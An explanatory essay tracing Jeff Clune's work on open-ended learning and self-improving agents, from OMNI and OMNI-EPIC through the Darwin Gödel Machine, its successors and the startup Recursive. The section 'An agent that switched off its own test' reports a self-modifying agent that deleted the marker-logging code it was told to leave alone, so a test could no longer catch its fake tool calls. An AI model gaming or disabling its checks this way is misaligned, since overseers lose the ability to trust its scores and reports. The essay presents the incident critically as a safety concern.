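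One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues hid 15 interesting tasks among 1,023 extremely hard ones and 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. If the agent were learning the 105 easier tasks equally fast, a program guided only by progress would spend 86% of its practice on the boring ones. That share would drop to 0.6% if the language model labeled every task correctly.

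OMNI beat random selection and learning progress alone in Crafter and two other simulated worlds. However, the researchers had decided beforehand which Crafter tasks were interesting, so the result depends on GPT-3's judgments matching theirs. A model of human taste might also rule out a skill whose value nobody has noticed yet, which is a drawback in a method meant to make discoveries.

### OMNI-EPIC: tasks written as code

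OMNI could select tasks well, but only from the kinds its designers had set up. In 2019 Clune argued that an AI-generating algorithm would need to be able to produce any possible learning environment, a property he named Darwin Completeness. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) moved towards this property by having a language model write the environments as computer code. The project was a collaboration between Cully's group, by then at Imperial College London, and Zhang and Clune in Vancouver.

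The archive in OMNI-EPIC holds tasks, including ones that agents failed to learn. The system picks a task at random, finds the most similar ones in the archive, and gives them to a language model, which proposes a new task. If the new task is to cross a bridge with moving segments, for example, a language model writes a Python program that builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the attempt if the robot falls off. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error messages and up to five tries to fix it.

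A second check then rejects the task if it is not interestingly different from its nearest neighbours in the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a scientist who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. If the task passes, an agent trains on it and an automatic detector judges whether the agent has succeeded.

Because the model also writes the reward, one scene can yield different tasks. For example, kicking a ball into a moving target and steering it around the target use the same objects but opposite rewards. Faldor and colleagues report that the system kept generating varied tasks and adjusted their difficulty to what the agents had learned.

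Python code can in principle describe any environment that a computer can simulate, but OMNI-EPIC used one physics simulator and mostly one simple robot, which could move forwards or backwards, turn, jump or do nothing. It also trained a separate specialist for each task, as the second version of POET had done. The collection of skills grows, but no single agent acquires them all, so OMNI-EPIC does much more to generate environments than to produce a general learner.

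### The events Clune organised, and those where he spoke

Clune's CV gives a fairly clear picture of his part in running these communities.

| Year | Event or body | Clune's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010, 2011 | Generative and Developmental Systems track at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation | Co-chair |
| 2013 | AAAI symposium on how AI research should abstract intelligence | Co-organiser |
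| 2013–2017 | International Society of Artificial Life | Elected board member |
| 2014 | Workshop on artificial life and the web | Co-organiser |
| 2019 | Half-day tutorial at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference | Speaker with Stanley and Lehman |
| 2020 | ICLR workshop on agents that remember, adapt and generalise | Co-organiser |
| 2020 | NeurIPS workshop on meta-learning | Co-organiser |
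| 2023 | NeurIPS workshop on Agent Learning in Open-Endedness (ALOE) | Invited speaker |
| 2026 | ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement | Invited speaker |

Until 2017, Clune mostly held posts in communities already interested in evolution. The ICML tutorial brought the subject to mainstream machine learning. It covered recent advances in population-based search for deep neural networks, a family of methods that develop many candidates at once and that includes novelty search and MAP-Elites. The two workshops in 2020 were on related topics, but neither was mainly about open-endedness.

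People other than Clune founded the Agent Learning in Open-Endedness (ALOE) workshop series. The first workshop took place at ICLR in 2022, and ICLR's page for it lists eight organisers, including Minqi Jiang, Jack Parker-Holder, Michael Dennis, Mikayel Samvelyan and Tim Rocktäschel, who had co-supervised Jiang's doctorate at University College London. NeurIPS lists seven organisers for the second workshop, with Jiang again first and neither Rocktäschel nor Clune among them.

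Several of these organisers had developed their own way of generating training environments and didn't need Clune to introduce them to the subject. Their method favours environments with high "regret", a large gap between the best known score and the agent's average. But the older researchers had a prominent place at the first workshop, where Stanley gave a talk on why open-endedness matters to machine learning and Lehman presented the paper on control and creativity he had written with Ecoffet and Clune. Cully spoke at the second workshop (*Adaptive Machines*, 2023), and its call for papers listed quality diversity as a topic (NeurIPS, *Agent Learning in Open-Endedness (ALOE)*, 2023).

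People also moved from this community to Clune's lab. Aaron Dharna and Cong Lu had posters at the first workshop. Dharna became Clune's doctoral student, and Lu became his postdoc.

Another group organised the recursive self-improvement workshop. ICLR's *AI with Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a committee that includes Mingchen Zhuge and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work on self-improving programs long predates Clune's. Two of the seven items on its reading list are Schmidhuber's pages, and one is a paper on self-improving agents from Clune's group. The workshop accepted 110 papers, according to ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026), and gave an Outstanding Paper Award to one that Clune wrote with Yiming Xiong and Shengran Hu.

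### Use by other groups

Quality diversity has spread beyond Clune's co-authors. At the first ALOE workshop, Stefanos Nikolaidis, Matthew Fontaine and others presented a version of MAP-Elites that saves time by predicting results instead of simulating every candidate. Julian Togelius, who had criticised Go-Explore in 2018, joined Nikolaidis and Fontaine on another quality-diversity paper there. Clune's CV lists no papers with any of the three. Nikolaidis's group also maintains pyribs, a software library for quality diversity. Another widely used library, QDax, comes partly from Cully's group, so it is better evidence of Cully's influence than of independent uptake.

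The clearest industrial use of quality diversity is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. In this system, language models repeatedly rewrite programs and automatic tests score them. It stores the programs in a database inspired partly by MAP-Elites and partly by an older technique that evolves several populations separately. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project by Samvelyan and others, applied quality diversity to testing the safety of language models.

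POET's influence is harder to judge. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) used POET to develop robots' bodies as well as their controllers, but one of its authors, Kai Olav Ellefsen, had been a visitor in Clune's laboratory.

Dennis, Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel helped write the 2024 DeepMind paper that called open-endedness essential for superhuman AI. Clune was not an author, though he was advising DeepMind at the time. Later that year, all four worked on Genie 2, a DeepMind model that generates playable worlds.

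## How far has the idea of AI-generating algorithms spread?

Language models that can write code gave Clune's group at the University of British Columbia a new way to build an AI-generating algorithm. A program could use a language model to write and improve other programs, rather than evolve small neural networks from scratch. Clune did most of this work with two doctoral students, Jenny Zhang and Shengran Hu, and the postdoc Cong Lu.

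Hu, Lu and Clune began with *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2025), or ADAS. People usually hand-write the parts of an agent that surround its foundation model, such as the prompts, the tools and the steps for checking an answer. ADAS gives this job to another agent, called the meta agent. The meta agent, which itself never changes, writes new agents as code, tests them on a benchmark, and uses the results to write better ones.

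Lu, Hu and Clune also worked with the Tokyo company Sakana AI and others on The AI Scientist, which *Nature* published in 2026. It produces machine-learning papers automatically, from the idea through the code and experiments to the writing, and includes an automatic reviewer. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of papers than workshops do.

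### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the separate meta agent and had a coding agent rewrite itself. The "Gödel Machine" in the name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), which described a program that changes its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system. An extra tool, for example, might help one model and confuse another. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore tries each change and measures the result.

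It starts with one simple agent, a foundation model that can run commands and edit files, and repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent. The program favours agents with high scores and few working children, but it can pick any agent in the archive.
2. Propose a change. A model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and suggests one new feature.
3. Rewrite. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
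4. Test. The child tries ten programming tasks, and gets more if it does well.
5. Store. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Unlike the archive in MAP-Elites, this one has no grid and no competition for places. Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at improving itself, and the system relies on this.

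Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, and also ran versions of the system with parts removed. SWE-bench Verified has tasks from real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the best scorer as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
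| Starting agent does all the rewriting, as in ADAS | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

On the whole of Polyglot the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Self-modification added 11 points on SWE-bench, but an agent that never changed still achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement by rewriting others. Removing the archive lowered the score far more. However, the version without an archive was a weak comparison because it had to build on its latest working agent even when the last change had made that agent worse. The version that kept an archive but always chose the best scorer is a fairer test of whether weaker agents are worth keeping, and it finished about 10 points behind the full system. In the main run, the score fell twice along the final agent's line of ancestors. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the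 full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

A human engineer might have made the changes it found. It learned to edit parts of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some of these changes carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original Claude 3.5, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini scored only about one point higher than the starting agent when either Claude model ran it, so the claim that the improvements are general is only partly right.

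### An agent that switched off its own test

In a separate experiment, the DGM had to fix a fault in Claude 3.5, which sometimes wrote out results for tests it had never run. The researchers had the agent's code log a special marker whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had deleted the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the test could no longer detect the fault. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing invented tool results from the model's output. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

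The researchers ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of malicious behaviour. They could also trace the cheat through the archive, which records every change. Still, the cheat is a small, real example of the problem that Clune and his colleagues had written about in 2019 and 2020, and it appeared even though the system had one narrow goal and people were reading its logs.

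### Choosing parents by their descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in Schmidhuber's group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, found a weakness in how the DGM picks parent agents. Their paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, showed that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. For the DGM, the correlation between the two, giving more weight to agents with more test results, was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

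Their alternative scores an agent by its whole family. If C(a) is agent a together with all its descendants so far, and s and f count the tasks that each member has passed and failed, then the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\sum_{a'\in C(a)} s(a')}{\sum_{a'\in C(a)} \left(s(a')+f(a')\right)}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, and a clade is an ancestor with all its descendants. In an invented example, agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its two children pass 4 each, while agent B passes 8 and its children pass 12 and 13. The DGM would favour A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's family passes 33 out of 60 and A's passes 20 out of 60. The correlation with later success rose to 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

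With the same starting agent and 800 task attempts each, the new system reached 56.7% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench and the DGM reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computation is more convincing, since the new system used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231. Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's original machine, but only under generous assumptions, such as that searching for proofs uses no resources.

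### Hyperagents

The DGM also could not edit the procedure in step 2 that decides what to change, which people had written specifically for coding. A second difficulty outside coding is that getting better at a task such as writing poetry does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes in a single program that can edit all of its own code. Zhang did the work as an intern at Meta, and Clune and Minqi Jiang were among the co-authors. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. On papers they had not seen, the hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71%, compared with 63% for the reviewer from The AI Scientist. The original DGM scored zero. A version adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, but the difference between it and the hyperagents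 was not statistically significant. On coding, the hyperagents did about as well as the DGM.

The more interesting test was whether the hyperagents had learned how to improve things in general. The researchers took hyperagents trained to review papers and design rewards for a simulated robot, and gave them the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes changes and gave it 50 attempts to write a better grader. The best graders had a median accuracy of 63%, while the untrained version made no progress. Transferring only the part that makes changes worked almost as well (62%). The hyperagents had built a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked, both of which are useful for any task.

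This advantage mostly disappeared with time. After 200 rounds of self-modification, the experienced version reached 64% and the beginner 61%, which was not a significant difference. Experience gave a head start, but there is no good evidence yet that the gains keep compounding. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The foundation model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents stayed fixed.

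### The method travels further than the name

*Darwin Gödel Machine* cites Clune's 2019 paper repeatedly and ends with the prospect of "self-improving AI systems and AI-Generating Algorithms". Groups outside his circle adopted the system but mostly describe it in different terms.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* does not cite the 2019 paper. Wang and colleagues credit the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 about machines that design better machines, and Schmidhuber's work from 1987 onwards. This is unsurprising, since the paper comes from Schmidhuber's group. But they built their experiments on the DGM's published code and thank Zhang and Hu for advice.

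Surveys classify the work similarly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the DGM in a line of open-ended evolutionary systems inspired by the Gödel machine, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) covers this family under "Gödel-Style Recursive Self-Improvement". Open-endedness remains part of the vocabulary, but the field's label comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

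More successors appeared in 2026. *Mendel Gödel Machine* is another self-improving coding agent, and *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* cites both it and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *who evaluates the evaluator*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a system that keeps an archive of agents and chooses among them by the family score. The idea also had sources other than the DGM. In 2024, another group had published Gödel Agent, which also rewrites its own code. A third group developed the Self-Improving Coding Agent at about the same time as the DGM, but without the DGM's open-ended archive.

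Clune now treats the two terms as equivalent, writing in a 2026 essay of "AI-generating algorithms (aka self-improving AI)". This makes the idea easier to recognise but blurs a distinction. The 2019 paper described an outer process that produces an intelligent machine but need not be intelligent or able to change itself. Evolution, its main example, did not redesign itself on purpose. By that definition, ADAS is as much a step towards an AI-GA as the DGM is, although only the DGM improves itself.

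### Recursive

Recursive, the company that Clune co-founded in January 2026, brought the term back into use. Its home page lists AI-generating algorithms among its team's fields. It also repeats the 2019 paper's main argument, that learned methods replace hand-designed ones as computing power and data grow, and describes human intelligence as the product of open-ended processes that "grow an archive of interestingly different discoveries".

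Recursive announced itself in May with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, GV (Google's venture-capital arm) and Greycroft led the round, AMD Ventures and Nvidia took part, and the company had no technical results to show then.

Some headlines call Cong Lu a co-founder, which appears to be wrong. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* and The Next Web (2026) name the same eight founders: Richard Socher (chief executive), Tim Rocktäschel, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian, Tim Shi and Clune. Lu probably works at the company, though, because GV mentions four employees who wrote the DGM paper with Clune, and Lu was one of Clune's only four co-authors on that paper.

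Recursive's first results came on 11 June. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system set records on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up low-level code for graphics chips. It is closer to the 2019 idea than the DGM was, because it works on how models learn and not only on the code around a finished model. In July the company signed a $410 million agreement to run the system on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026).

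### Why Clune builds it anyway

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has thought about the question for over a decade and lost sleep over it. Two of his reasons, the likely benefits and the inevitability of the technology, resemble those he gave in 2019, though he now names benefits such as cures for diseases and concludes that he should help make the technology safe. His third reason, which is new, is that open-ended search can itself find dangerous behaviour in AI models. He cites Rainbow Teaming and two projects with Lu that look for models' hidden abilities and weaknesses.

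*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* had already taken the critical position stated in its title in 2025. Clune's commitment is weaker. He promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and scale up that work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful, which leaves the company to decide when more is needed. The argument from inevitability is also incomplete, because even if somebody is bound to build the technology, a well-funded new company may bring the date forward and leave safety researchers less time. The third reason is the best supported, since automated searches for failures do work. But the agent that deleted its markers shows that a system able to edit itself may also learn to get around such checks.

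### The debt to human-made models

None of the published agent systems built the models they run on. People designed Claude and GPT-5 and trained them largely on human writing. The DGM and its successors improve the code around those models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the foundation model limits what their system can do.

The DGM took two weeks to get from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench using Claude 3.5. Wang and colleagues took a starting agent from the DGM's code, ran it with the newer GPT-5 mini, and got 40% before any self-improvement. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the better model seems to have supplied much of the same gain immediately. Better surrounding code still helped, raising the score with Claude 3.7 from 19.0% to 59.5%.

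In his 2019 paper, Clune suggested letting the algorithm draw on the internet and allowed for hybrids of AI-GAs and the manual approach, so a system that starts from a language model does not contradict the paper. But it weakens his forecast that an AI-GA would probably reach general AI first, because the most capable systems so far came from people choosing an architecture and a training method and then scaling them up. Automated search came later and built on those systems.

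The forecast could still come true in a different form if AI systems take over the design of their successors. One step towards this would be an agent that rewrites its own training script to update its foundation model. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because training such models takes so much computation. Recursive's records suggest that automated research can already improve on the best known ways of training a model, at least where a benchmark provides a clear score.
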